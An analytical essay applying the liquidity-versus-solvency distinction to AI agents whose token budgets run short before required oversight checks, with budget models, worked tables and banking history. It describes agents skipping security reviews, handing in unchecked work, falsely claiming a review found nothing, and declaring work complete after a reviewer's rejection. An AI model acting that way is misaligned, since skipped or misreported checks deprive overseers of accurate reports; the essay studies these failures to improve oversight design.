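# When Oversight Falls Due: Do AI Agents Fail on Liquidity or on Solvency?

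## What liquidity and solvency mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Companies that run agents usually limit what a task may cost, and they often require the agent to pass a check before anyone accepts the work. For example, a coding agent might have 100,000 tokens to add a feature to a program and run a required security review before it hands in the work. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers meter its use in them. The agent writes the code, fixes what breaks, and reaches the review with 3,000 tokens left.

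The remaining 3,000 tokens are not enough for a review. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for programmers who use the AI company's Claude models, gives a small example in which Claude audits code for security problems, also on a budget of 100,000 tokens. The audit takes three short turns and uses 19,000 tokens, including 2,800 for the output of the first scan for vulnerable packages. The agent with 3,000 left could read that output but do almost nothing about it. It can stop with the review undone, hand in the code unreviewed, or write a line claiming that the review found nothing.

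In finance, someone has a liquidity problem if they have enough to cover everything they owe but can't pay on the day it's due, and a solvency problem if they owe more than everything they have. An agent that has used 97,000 of its 100,000 tokens on a feature, and still has to do a 19,000-token review, could be in either situation. Perhaps the feature needed only 70,000 tokens, and the agent used the rest because it kept rewriting a part that already worked. The feature and the review would then have needed 89,000 tokens together, so a more careful run could have completed both, and the problem is liquidity. Or perhaps nobody could have built the feature with fewer than 97,000 tokens. The whole job then needed 116,000, which exceeds the budget in whatever order the agent does the work, and the problem is solvency. The log shows 3,000 tokens left and a review due in both cases.

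### Budgets, checks and due dates

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which most agents work. The model receives a task and a list of tools, reasons briefly, calls a tool, reads the output, and repeats this until it decides to stop. Every pass uses resources, including for reading the output, and the agent does not fully control how long that output will be.

The budget is the limited stock of tokens, time, steps, money or permissions available for the task. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, mainly the tokens the model uses for reasoning, from an external budget, such as the money, time or warehouse space its actions commit. Under its definition, a run that exceeds its token cap ends there and counts as a failure. A rule like this, which ends the run as soon as it reaches a limit, is a hard stop. Anthropic's task budget is less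 strict. Claude sees a running countdown and paces itself by it, but may go slightly over to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A separate setting enforces the hard cap on each request.

An agent is also limited by its model's context window, the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and gives sizes from 200,000 to 1 million tokens for the company's models. When the window fills up, software can free some space by summarizing the older part of the conversation, which Anthropic calls compaction, but this doesn't restore the tokens already used from the agent's budget. So an agent can have plenty of budget left and still lack the room to read a long audit report, at least until it compacts the conversation.

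An oversight obligation is a check, audit, approval or renewed authorization that the agent must complete and that uses some of its budget. The code-hosting site GitHub imposes something close to this by default. Under its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), GitHub scans code from agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex for vulnerabilities, compares newly added packages with a database of known flaws, and looks for leaked credentials. If it finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalizing the pull request, the formal proposal to merge the code. GitHub does the scanning, but the agent makes the repairs. Nobody knows how large those repairs are until the scan has run, so an obligation can use far more of the agent's budget than the check itself.

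The due date is the point in the task when the agent must meet the obligation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three moments for a check. A system can examine the whole plan before execution, if one exists. It can examine each action just before taking it, without knowing what later actions will be. Or it can review the record after the task ends, when it is too late to prevent harm. The security review in the opening case is due when the agent hands in the work, before anyone relies on it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a check at this point a completion gate if the agent rechecks its own work, and an independent review if a separate model checks it.

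Checks at hand-in are the most likely to be missed because the budget has run out, and there are real cases like the opening one. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write computer games, one coding agent reached its 60-turn limit just after writing a program to test its game in a browser, before running it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the reviewing model correctly found a defect, but the agent reached the 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

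### The house and the unpaid bill

The Federal Reserve's explainer *What is the difference between a bank’s liquidity and its capital?* illustrates the two ideas with a family's finances. Liquidity is the cash, checking and savings the family can quickly use to pay bills. Capital is everything the family owns, including its home, minus everything it owes, such as the mortgage. A firm is solvent as long as its assets are worth more than its liabilities.

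Suppose a family owns a house worth $400,000, owes $250,000 on it, and has $300 in the bank. A $900 bill is due on Friday, but the next salary doesn't arrive until Monday. The family can't pay on time, even though its assets exceed its debts by about $150,000. Such households are common, and economists call them "wealthy hand-to-mouth." *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (Kaplan, Violante and Weidner, 2014) uses surveys from eight countries to document people who hold little or no cash despite owning sizable assets that are costly to sell. Now suppose a neighbor has $5,000 in the bank and owes $450,000 on an identical house. The neighbor can pay the same bill on Friday but is insolvent, because the debt exceeds the neighbor's assets by $45,000.

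Usage varies on that last point. In *The Theory of Money and Credit*, the economist Ludwig von Mises called a bank liquid only if it could meet all its liabilities in full and on time. Under that definition, every liquid bank is also solvent, though a solvent bank need not be liquid, and the neighbor is neither liquid nor solvent. The Federal Reserve's notion of liquidity mainly concerns near-term bills, so the neighbor would count as liquid for now.

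For AI agents, the two terms need definitions that cannot overlap. A solvency failure occurs when no plan within the resources of the whole task covers both the necessary work and all required checks. A liquidity failure occurs when such a plan exists, but the resources the agent can use when a check is due do not cover that check. An agent that runs out of tokens at a review therefore counts as insolvent if its budget was always too small for the task, even though an observer sees only the shortage at the review.

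The word "usable" matters because tokens that arrive after a review is due can't be used to complete it on time. In the version of the opening case where the code really does need 97,000 tokens, the agent's quota might renew at midnight with another 50,000, while the review is due at eleven. The whole job needs 116,000 tokens, and the agent will have had 150,000 by midnight but only 100,000 by eleven. An hour's delay would fix the shortfall. This is the purest form of liquidity failure, like that of the family waiting for Monday's salary.

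### The hypothesis and its rivals

If agents fail on liquidity, the timing of checks should matter. The hypothesis is that moving the checks' due dates changes how often agents stop or take shortcuts, even when the checks require the same total resources. An agent takes a shortcut when it finishes the task by skipping, faking or weakening a required step.

An experiment could test this hypothesis by giving the same agent the same tasks, the same 100,000 tokens and a review that always uses 19,000, and changing only when the review falls due. If just as many runs stop or take shortcuts with the late date as with the early one, the hypothesis is false for those tasks, and the due date revealed a shortage but did not cause it.

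The count has to include both skipped reviews and unfinished runs. On a job that needs 116,000 tokens, an early review gets done, but the run then stops partway through the coding. Someone who counted only skipped reviews would wrongly conclude that reviewing early had solved the problem. The total number of tokens needed also has to stay fixed, so that only the timing of the review changes. Zhang and colleagues tried completion gates that also fire once 80% of the time limit has passed, and on average these solved more tasks than gates that fire only when the agent finishes. But the early gates also check runs that would otherwise have timed out unchecked, so they change the amount of checking as well as its timing.

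The most direct alternative explanation is insolvency, meaning that the checks require too many resources in total, whenever they are due. On this view, a bigger budget or a less demanding review would help, but rescheduling the checks would not. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives this view some support, since agents failed to verify outdated limits in inherited memory less often as their checking budget grew. Often, though, the evidence fits either illiquidity or insolvency. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write programs that check other agents' work, and they explore and test their own work on a single budget. Many high-effort runs exhaust that budget with some checks still unresolved. Either a bigger budget or an earlier end to exploration might have let the agents resolve them.

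The agent may also lack the ability to do the work or the check, whatever its budget or deadline. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own capabilities into something cheap and reusable. The budget cut off 21 of 60 runs, but most agents fell short for reasons beyond the budget. A lack of ability can also look like a timing effect. Anthropic notes that a model's accuracy and recall degrade as its context grows, so a model may do a late review badly even with plenty of tokens left. A fair test would need to include some late reviews with tokens to spare.

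Poor forecasting is also a lack of ability, but it can cause a liquidity failure. Lin and colleagues found that agents recognize too late that a task will not fit its budget. Such an agent is short when its work falls due because it did not foresee the problem, and an earlier due date might well prevent the failure. If so, the hypothesis holds for that agent, and better forecasting would be one remedy.

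The remaining explanation is that the agent ignores rules whatever its budget, so it would skip the review as readily with 80,000 tokens left as with 3,000. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. It had spent less than half of its model-access budget. Neither liquidity nor solvency explains this early stop, which the paper attributes to a poor sense of what an agent can do in a few hours. That would make it a failure of ability rather than disregard for rules.

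### Where the analogy is strained

A household can be solvent but short of cash because its income arrives later. An agent usually gets its whole budget at the start, so it lacks this most familiar reason for illiquidity. An agent with 100,000 tokens and a review that needs 19,000 could set aside 19,000 for checks only at the first step, and it would never be short at the review. If it still runs short on a job that fit within its budget, it has used too many tokens on other work, which might be better described as bad budgeting than as illiquidity. The liquidity analogy fits better when an agent receives more resources during the task, such as revenue, a renewed quota or a granted extension. It also fits when the scarce resource is room in the context window, which compaction can restore.

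An AI agent has no creditors. Nobody lends it tokens and expects them back, and nobody can seize what it holds, so rescuing an agent differs from rescuing a firm. Most central banks give emergency loans only to solvent firms, according to *Solvency as a requirement for emergency liquidity support* (Rappaport and Vrbaski, 2025), partly because an insolvent firm may never repay. An operator who grants an agent another 20,000 tokens wants only finished work in return, and the grant can rescue a job that was too big for its original budget as well as one that the agent mismanaged. Legal scholarship has proposed arrangements that would put agents in a position closer to a firm's. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents need computing power much as people need food, and outlines an "A-corp", an entity whose resources would grow if the AI systems controlling it did well and could also run out.

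The most serious difference is that an agent may skip a check without anyone noticing. A family that misses an electricity payment hears from the company, but an agent that skips its security review may hand in code that looks just like reviewed code, and may even report that the review went well. Human supervision does not reliably catch skipped checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants tested agents' work and looked over the results, but none of this turned up the evidence needed to reveal a hidden fault. Defaults on debt are recorded because creditors want their money, whereas counts of agents' shortcuts depend on how hard people look for them. A low count may therefore mean only that nobody looked hard.

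Solvency is also hard to establish, for both banks and agents. Rappaport and Vrbaski point out that it has no universally accepted definition, and that in distressed markets it may be unclear whether a particular firm is solvent. For an agent, the uncertainty is whether any plan would have fitted the budget. A researcher can investigate this by rerunning the agent, which a central banker cannot do with a bank. If the same agent, starting again from the same files, finishes the code and the review using 89,000 tokens, a plan within the original 100,000 existed. Ten failed reruns would suggest insolvency but not prove it, since the agent may have missed a plan that fitted the budget.

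## A budget model with due dates

Anyone who knows how much a task needs can calculate whether any plan fits the budget. Let $B$ be the stock of resources the agent starts with, and let $R(t)$ be $B$ plus all top-ups (resources that arrive during the task) received by time $t$. The necessary work uses $W$ and the required checks use $C$. Each check has a due date.

If the task ends at time $T$, the job is solvent when total resources cover total costs:

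$$R(T) \ge W + C$$

Liquidity requires a similar comparison at every due date. Let $S(d)$ be everything the agent has spent by the due date $d$, on work and on checks, including the cost of the check due at that moment. The agent is liquid at $d$ if

$$R(d) \ge S(d)$$

Now suppose the agent has its whole budget from the start and every cost is fixed, so that it spends exactly $W$ on work and $C$ on checks in whatever order it does them. Without top-ups, $R(d)$ equals $B$ on every date. Spending only accumulates, so $S(d)$ can never exceed the final total of $W + C$. If the job is solvent, then

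$$S(d) \le W + C \le B = R(d)$$

and the agent can pay for every check when it falls due. In this simplest case, timing alone can't cause a failure. Take the coding agent with 100,000 tokens, a feature that needs 70,000 and a review that needs 19,000. It will have used 54,000 tokens by the end of a review halfway through the work, or 89,000 by the end of a review at hand-in, and both fit.

The liquidity condition comes from banking. Drehmann and Nikolaou (2010), in *Funding liquidity risk*, call a bank liquid if, at each point in time, the money going out is no more than the money coming in plus the money it holds. A bank holds its starting stock plus past receipts minus past payments, and substituting this into their formula gives $R(d) \ge S(d)$. They trace liquidity risk to mismatched timing between revenues and outlays, and note that the mismatch wouldn't matter if a bank could always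 borrow against its future income. Kapadia, Drehmann and colleagues describe the same ideal case, in which solvent banks can always borrow to meet random demands for cash, so their health depends only on their assets and liabilities. An agent that holds its whole budget from the start doesn't need to borrow to be just as safe from bad timing, because it has no future income to wait for.

Agents usually have several budgets. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes formal contracts that set separate limits on an agent's tokens, calls to other software, web searches, computing time and money. Exceeding any one limit ends the run. Both conditions therefore have to hold for each resource, since an agent with 50,000 tokens but no time left can't do a review. Such a contract can make a review a condition for success, but its time limit applies to the contract as a whole. The model here adds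 a due date for each check.

*Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) measured a case in which the required steps didn't fit the total budget. It gave 1,000 questions about financial reports to two systems built on the same model. One answered in a single call to the model, while the other had to plan, draft an answer and then check it. With a budget of 1,000 tokens (counting each input token as about a sixth of an output token, in line with prices), the single-call system answered 180 questions correctly and the other answered 1. Planning used so much of the budget that almost no run could draft an answer, and no order of the steps would have made them all fit. With 1,500 tokens they did fit, and the system with the required steps answered 24% of questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for the single-call system. Planning is not an oversight obligation, but the same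 arithmetic applies to required oversight steps.

Checks can cost more than the work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent proposed three candidates for every step and a verifier scored them, which raised the total cost to 2.16 times that of the agent working alone. A budget of twice the agent's usual cost would not have covered the average run.

An insolvent job doesn't always end in a missed check. Anthropic says Claude may decline a task, cut its scope drastically or stop early with a partial result when it sees a budget that is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming.

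### Uncertain costs

Agents rarely know in advance how many tokens a task will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. The run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. When asked to predict their own token use, all eight models guessed too low.

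A small example shows how uncertainty affects the two conditions. An agent starts with a budget of 100 units and gets no top-ups. Its work has four stages, each of which uses 20 or 25 units with equal probability, so there are 16 equally likely sequences. The operator could require one 12-unit check after the last stage or a 3-unit check after each stage. The operator could also set aside part of the budget at the start as a reserve that the agent can use only for checks. A reserve of 12 units leaves 88 for the work.

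| Stages costing 25 | Cases (of 16) | Work plus checks | One check at the end | Four checks of 3 | Reserve of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 92 | Everything done | Everything done | Everything done |
| 1 | 4 | 97 | Everything done | Everything done | Everything done |
| 2 | 6 | 102 | Check missed | Last check missed | Work unfinished |
| 3 | 4 | 107 | Check missed | Work unfinished | Work unfinished |
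| 4 | 1 | 112 | Check missed | Work unfinished | Work unfinished |

All three arrangements succeed fully in the same 5 cases. The agent doesn't know its costs beforehand, but they are fixed in each case, so the earlier derivation applies. All three work if the costs total 100 or less, and no arrangement can work if the total is higher. Every shortfall in the table is therefore a solvency failure.

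Timing still determines what goes undone. With one check at the end, the agent always finishes the work but has too little budget left for the check in 11 cases. With four small checks, two expensive stages leave it 1 unit for a last check that needs 3, and three or four expensive stages leave it unable to finish the work. With a reserve, it always has enough for the check, but in 11 cases the work is unfinished. Counting only finished work with a missing check would give 11 failures for the single check, 6 for the four small checks and none for the reserve, although all three arrangements succeed equally often.

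A slightly larger budget can prevent failures that no schedule can. With 102 units instead of 100, the agent succeeds in 11 of the 16 cases, and with 112 it always succeeds. Anthropic advises programmers to measure how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, and to start from the 99th percentile, a level that only one task in a hundred exceeds. In the example, that rule gives 112 if the measured runs include the checks and 100 if they include only the work. With 100 units, the agent fails in 11 of the 16 cases. An operator who follows the advice but adds the checks later could therefore still produce an insolvent job.

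Uncertainty also makes it hard to stop an agent before it exceeds its budget. Ye and Tan point out that software can count the tokens a model call uses only after the call ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the worst case before each call. The software adds the tokens already used, the length of the prompt and the longest reply it will allow, and makes the call only if the sum fits the budget.

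Such caution also prevents some successes. Suppose the agent with four small checks starts its last stage only if it has at least 28 units left, which is enough to guarantee that it can complete both the stage and the check after it. It will then never finish work that it can't check. But it will also stop short in 3 of the 5 cases that would have succeeded, those in which one of the first three stages used many units and the last would have used few.

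Fixing the division of a budget in advance can also lower accuracy. Chang and colleagues gave a model 4,000 tokens per question to generate candidate answers and then compare them, a simple form of work and checking. Average accuracy on four sets of reasoning questions was 59.3% when the split was fixed in advance and 60.5% when the switch from generating to comparing was decided along the way. The comparisons were optional and had no due date, so the result concerns how many tokens to use for checking, not when a check falls due. It suggests that a fixed reserve slightly lowers accuracy even when its size has been tuned beforehand, as it was here.

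### A budget that arrives gradually

Suppose instead that the agent starts with nothing and receives 25 units before each of four periods. The work requires 22 units per period, and the checks require 12 in total. Over the whole task, the agent receives 100 units and needs 88 for work and 12 for checks, so the task is solvent with nothing to spare.

If the check is due after the first period, the agent has received 25 units and spent 22, leaving 3 for a check that requires 12. It has 6 units after the second period, 9 after the third and 12 after the fourth, so it can fund a single check only at the end. It can also fund the check in four instalments of 3, each using exactly what is left over from that period. If all 100 units had been available from the start, the agent would have had 78 left after the first period, so the missed check is a liquidity failure that involves no overspending.

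This is the reverse of the case of the coding agent that reaches its review with 3,000 tokens left. Late checks are at risk when an agent gets its whole budget at the start, because it may have used most of it by then. If resources arrive gradually, the early checks are at risk instead, since the agent has not yet received the resources they need. Moving all checks to the start of a task would therefore protect an agent with its full budget up front but harm one that receives its budget over time.

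Engineers who design radio transmitters that run on harvested energy face the same constraint. In *Optimal Packet Scheduling in an Energy Harvesting Communication System* (2010), the hardest part of the problem is that a transmitter can't use energy before harvesting it. *Stochastic Routing and Scheduling Policies for Energy Harvesting Communication Networks* (2017) notes that a network can use no more energy than it harvests on average and still lack the energy to transmit at a particular moment. Staying within the average harvest corresponds to solvency, and having enough energy at each moment corresponds to liquidity.

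Project planners have worked out how to deal with such shortages. Leyman and Vanhoucke (2017), in *Capital– and resource–constrained project scheduling with net present value optimization*, require that a project's cash balance never fall below zero. Their example project starts with 30 units of money, pays out 75 over its life and takes in 80, so it is comfortably solvent. Yet under one schedule the balance falls to −5 between times 7 and 9, because two activities start together before either has brought in any money. Running one of them earlier prevents the shortage, because it then finishes and earns its 10 units by time 7, when the other has to start. This change lowers the project's value, after discounting later payments, from 3.16 to 2.86, a far smaller loss than halting the project would cause.

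An agent might also solve the problem by postponing work instead of the check. In the example with four periods, it could do only 13 of the first 22 units of work, spend 12 on the check, and make up the missing 9 units at 3 per period. This works only if the check doesn't need the postponed work. A review of a half-written feature may be worth little, so whether the agent can postpone work depends on what the check examines.

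Some quotas also make it impossible to save up for a late check. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes access to its models as capacity that refills continuously up to a maximum. Suppose the agent in the example could never hold more than 25 units. Each top-up would bring it back to 25 regardless of the 3 units left over, so it would still have only 3 after the fourth period. A single check that needs 12 units would therefore fail whether it came at the start or the end. Four instalments of 3 units would still work, because each would use the surplus from one period before the next top-up.

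Granted extensions are harder to classify. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an Anthropic demonstration, shows an agent researching a market with a cap of 10 cents. The software enforces the cap only between requests to the model, so it pauses the agent at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent has written anything. Avilla raises the cap to $5, and the agent resumes and finishes its brief at $1.83. Because the job needed far more than 10 cents, it was insolvent under the first cap, but under the second it was solvent and only had to wait for the money.

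Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who classifies such a failure has to say which resources count. A quota renewal with a known date belongs in the total from the beginning. If the total also included extensions that someone might grant later, almost any insolvent job would count as solvent. It makes more sense to judge the job by the resources promised at the start and to record an unplanned extension as a rescue.

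### Optional spending

The derivation also assumed that the agent uses only what the work needs. Suppose an agent has 100 units, the necessary work takes 80, and a check at the end takes 12. The agent finishes the work but keeps polishing it until it has used 95 units, leaving 5 for the check. The job needed 92 units, so a plan within the budget existed. A reserve of 12 units would have made the agent stop polishing at 88, leaving enough for the check.

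Something like this polishing appears in the programming runs that Bai and colleagues studied. When the same model worked on the same problem four times, the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Some of the extra spending therefore didn't improve accuracy, though a user watching a single run would have trouble telling a useless edit from a necessary one.

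The missed check is a liquidity failure by the definitions, but that label is open to dispute because no further resources are coming. Once the agent has spent more than 88 on the work, it cannot cover the check from anything it has or will receive. Someone who examined its position only at that point would call it insolvent, and someone who examined the whole run might say it had simply overspent.

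The term "liquidity failure" is still worth keeping because the due date makes a difference. If the check is due as soon as the agent finishes the 80 units of necessary work, the agent has 20 units left, enough for the 12-unit check and 8 units of polishing. A job that needs 102 units and has only 100 would fail whatever the due date. "Liquidity failure through overspending" is a clumsy but accurate name. These failures need a separate count from those caused by late top-ups, because an agent likely to waste resources needs an earlier due date, while an agent waiting for resources needs a later one.

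An early check doesn't cover the polishing that follows, and a late edit can break code that has passed review. A reserve keeps the check at the end and protects the budget needed to run it.

### What else makes timing matter

Besides top-ups and optional spending, due dates can matter because of hard stops, because the agent can skip a check, and because of what an early check reveals.

When a budget has a hard stop, even a small shortage means losing whatever comes last. Docker's *Budget*, a page for users of the software company's agent tools, describes limits on money, tokens and working time, any of which stops the run when crossed. Anthropic's *agent loop* shows how much the order of steps then matters. In its example, an agent fixes a bug in three turns that use tools and reports the result in a fourth. With a limit of three turns, the agent would fix the bug and see all the tests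 pass, but the run would end in an error with no final response. With a limit of two, the run would end before the fix. A pause like the one in Avilla's demonstration is milder, because the files and the conversation survive and someone can still pay for the missing step.

Whether an agent can skip the check determines whether a shortage leads to unchecked deliveries or to no delivery. In the example with uncertain costs, an agent with one check at the end finishes the work in all 16 cases. If the operator accepts work without the check, 11 of the 16 deliveries go out unchecked. If a gate blocks unchecked work, only 5 deliveries go out. The budget and due date are the same in both setups, and the jobs are equally insolvent. But without the gate, skipping the check makes an insolvent job look solvent, because the work alone never costs more than 100. This arithmetic doesn't show whether agents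 become more willing to skip checks as the budget runs out.

An early check can also change how much of the budget the rest of the task needs. Suppose the first stage of a job contains a mistake that takes 5 units to repair at once, but 20 after three more stages have come to depend on it. The budget is 100 units, the work apart from the repair takes 80, and the check takes 12 whether it is early or late. The whole job needs 97 units with an early check, which fits the budget, and 112 with a late one, which doesn't. The due date causes this failure by increasing the repair work. An experiment on timing would have to count those repairs, or it would attribute to liquidity a saving that came from doing less repair work.

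There is little evidence on whether early checks save more than they use. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, checking every step with three candidates shortened the average run from 46.4 steps to 38.2, and the agent solved 76.2% of tasks instead of 75.5%. But the checks used more than the shorter runs saved. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared a judge that stepped in only when the agent wanted to stop with one that also checked every five steps. With the better of two judging methods, the additional checks raised the agent's score from 24.9 to 26.5 on a set of computer tasks and from 54.0 to 54.9 on a set of web tasks. Since the second judge checked more often as well as earlier, the gain may come from more checking rather than earlier checking.

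Early information is useful even when it can't save the job. In the example with uncertain costs, a second expensive stage makes success impossible, and in 8 of the 11 failing cases it occurs before the last stage begins. An operator who added up the costs could stop at that point and keep the rest of the budget. Lin and colleagues estimated the savings from such stops by ending runs once the model declared the task impossible. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in runs that were going to fail, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

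Whether a check uses more of the budget at a later date also depends on how the budget counts tokens. Chang and colleagues count every token of every prompt, including material the model has already read. Under that rule, a review that includes the whole history of the task uses more of the budget near the end than near the start, because there is more history. Anthropic's task budget counts each piece of material once, however often the program resends it, so the same late review uses less of the budget. Two researchers could therefore give the same agent the same review on the same two dates, and only one of them would find that the later review used more of the budget.

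## Whether firms, banks and households default for lack of cash or lack of value

Economists can't rerun a bankruptcy as researchers can rerun an agent, so they use other methods to tell whether a debtor who stopped paying was short of cash or owed more than it had. They now have fairly good answers for some debtors, and the cause differs between them. Most US banks that failed before deposit insurance existed were probably insolvent, even those that failed just after a run. Most American homeowners who defaulted on underwater mortgages during and after the 2008 financial crisis did so because of a setback such as a lost job, and would have defaulted even if their homes had been worth more than their loans.

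### Three conditions for default

The standard model of corporate default ignores cash. It goes back to Merton's *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973). As lecture slides from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, summarize it, a firm has assets worth $V$ and a single debt with face value $F$, which it must repay at time $T$. It defaults if

$$V_T < F$$

The borrower cannot default before $T$, because no payment is due. The assets could lose most of their value and then recover, and the creditors would have no right to act.

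Black and Cox (1976), in *Valuing Corporate Securities*, gave creditors a way to act earlier. In their model the firm defaults at the time $\tau$ when the value of its assets first falls to a barrier $H$, which a debt contract might set:

$$\tau = \min\{t : V_t \le H_t\}$$

Default can now come before the debt is due, but the reason is still a lack of value.

Other models make default depend on cash. *Dynamic Default Contagion in Heterogeneous Interbank Systems* (2020) includes a version for banks, in which a bank defaults when its cash account $M$ drops below zero:

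$$\tau = \min\{t : M_t < 0\}$$

For an agent, the cash account is $R(t) - S(t)$, so this is the agent's liquidity condition failing.

The same firm can meet some of the three conditions and not others. Suppose a firm owes interest of 6 at the end of year 1, when it has only 4 in cash, and must repay 100 at the end of year 3. Its assets are worth 120 after one year, 80 after two and 130 after three, and its creditors may take over if that value falls to 85.

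| What the model compares | Condition | When the firm defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Value with debt at maturity | $V_T < F$ | Never, since 130 covers 100 |
| Value with a barrier at all times | $V_t \le H_t$ | Year 2, when value is 80 |
| Cash with payments due | $M_t < 0$ | Year 1, when 4 can't cover 6 |

*The financial health of a company and the risk of its default* (2023) argues that researchers in Merton's tradition model the wrong event. Comparing assets with liabilities shows whether a firm may be insolvent, but assets help only when they produce cash, and "debt counts when it must be paid". A defender of Merton could answer that the firm in the example has assets of 120 and owes 106, so somebody ought to lend it the 2 in cash that it lacks.

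How much a solvent firm can actually borrow is the crux. Liang, Lütkebohmert and Wei (2012), in *Funding Liquidity, Debt Tenor Structure, and Creditor's Belief*, consider a firm whose short-term creditors decide at fixed dates whether to renew their loans. The firm can raise only a fraction $\psi$ of the value of its assets at short notice. If the creditors who refuse to renew are owed $X$, the firm fails when

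$$\psi V < X$$

Suppose a firm has assets of 150 and debts of 120, of which 80 are short-term, and can raise half the value of its assets in cash, or 75. It survives if short-term creditors owed 70 demand repayment, but fails if all of them do, even though its assets exceed its debts by 30.

In this model, creditors start to withdraw while the firm can still pay them, and the firm becomes unable to pay them at a higher asset value than the one at which it becomes insolvent. A firm in steady decline therefore tends to have trouble with its creditors before it becomes insolvent. Someone who classified failures by which problem appeared first would call it illiquid, even if it was going to become insolvent anyway.

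Default also destroys value, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the firm was insolvent beforehand. Davydenko, Strebulaev and Zhao estimated this loss in *A Market-Based Study of the Cost of Default* (2011), using the market prices of debt and equity in firms that defaulted over 14 years. The average firm lost 21.7% of the value of its assets. Losses averaged 14.7% when firms renegotiated their bonds and 30.5% when they went bankrupt. A firm with assets of 110 and debts of 100 would be worth about 86 after an average default. Its creditors would recover less than they were owed and might wrongly conclude that it had been insolvent all along.

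In separate work from 2010, Davydenko found that a firm's cash reserves affect when it defaults, even after accounting for its economic prospects. Simply comparing cash-rich and cash-poor firms would be misleading, because a firm that expects trouble has more reason to hold cash.

### How a run can ruin a solvent bank

Banks are especially exposed to cash shortages because depositors can ask for their money at any time. In *Bank Failures*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) use a simple model to separate banks that fail only because of a run from banks that would have failed anyway.

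A bank holds cash $C$ and loans $L$, and owes its depositors $D$, which is more than its cash. Each dollar of loans will eventually pay back $\theta$ dollars. If nobody withdraws early, the bank ends up with $C + \theta L$, and it can repay everyone if this is at least $D$. It is therefore insolvent when

$$\theta < \theta^{Solvency} = \frac{D - C}{L}$$

Now suppose the depositors run. The bank pays out all its cash and closes, still owing $D - C$. A receiver, the official who winds up a failed bank, takes over the loans. They lose a share $\rho$ of their value, perhaps because the banker knew better than anyone how to collect them. The remaining depositors get all their money only if $(1-\rho)\theta L \ge D - C$. A run therefore leaves some depositors short when

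$$\theta < \theta^{Liquidity} = \frac{D - C}{(1-\rho)L}$$

For a bank with deposits of 90, cash of 10, loans of 100 and a 20% loss in receivership, the solvency threshold is $80/100 = 0.8$ and the liquidity threshold is $80/80 = 1.0$.

| $\theta$ | Assets without a run (90 owed) | Loans after a run (80 still owed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 56 | Insolvent with or without a run |
| 0.9 | 100 | 72 | Solvent, but a run can ruin it |
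| 1.05 | 115 | 84 | No reason to run |

At 0.9, a depositor who stays while everyone else runs gets back only 90 cents on the dollar. It makes sense to run if the others will run and to stay if they will stay. Between the two thresholds, a run can therefore cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened. Below 0.8, depositors should run whatever the others do, and the run only hastens a failure that would have happened anyway.

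Borrowing narrows the dangerous range. If the bank can borrow a fraction $\lambda$ of what its loans will pay, the upper threshold becomes $(D-C)/(\lambda L)$. When it can borrow 90%, the threshold falls from 1.0 to about 0.89. When it can borrow the full amount, the threshold is 0.8, and a run can no longer ruin a solvent bank.

More capital lowers both thresholds. If the owners had supplied 30 of the bank's funds instead of 20, deposits would be 80, and the thresholds would be 0.7 and about 0.88.

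A bank can also be insolvent and still have enough cash. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.7, but depositors holding 80 of the 90 never check on their bank or withdraw. The bank can pay everyone who does withdraw, so it stays open until its loans mature and repay less than it owes. An agent that could never have finished its task within its budget is in much the same position until a check comes due.

### What creditors of failed banks recovered

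The model also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart afterwards. After a run, the remaining creditors recover a share $(1-\rho)\theta L/(D-C)$ of what the bank owes them, which equals $1-\rho$ for a bank exactly at the solvency threshold. If receivership destroys 20% of the loans' value, a bank whose creditors recover less than 80 cents on the dollar was already insolvent, while one whose creditors recover between 80 cents and a dollar was solvent and failed because of the run.

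Correia and colleagues applied this reasoning to federally chartered (national) banks that failed between 1865 and 1934. Receivers collected enough from the average bank's assets to cover 75% of its debts. The figure was 72% for banks that had lost more than 7.5% of their deposits just before failing, so the banks that suffered runs seem to have been, if anything, weaker than average. Runs on solvent banks account for 8% of the failures if receivership destroyed no value, and for 22% if it destroyed 20% of the value.

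Correia and colleagues regard both assumptions as extreme. The 21.7% that Davydenko and colleagues found for firms makes the higher one look less extreme. But bank receivers usually collected loans over several years and needed a court order to sell them, which should have limited the losses. Even at 22%, most of the failures were insolvencies.

Other records also show that failing banks had less capital and more bad loans than surviving ones up to five years before they failed, and that their finances worsened in much the same way whether or not a run occurred. The federal regulator of national banks recorded a cause for over 2,000 failures, mostly before 1929. It cited a run or a lack of liquidity in fewer than 20 cases, and most often cited losses, fraud or a poor local economy.

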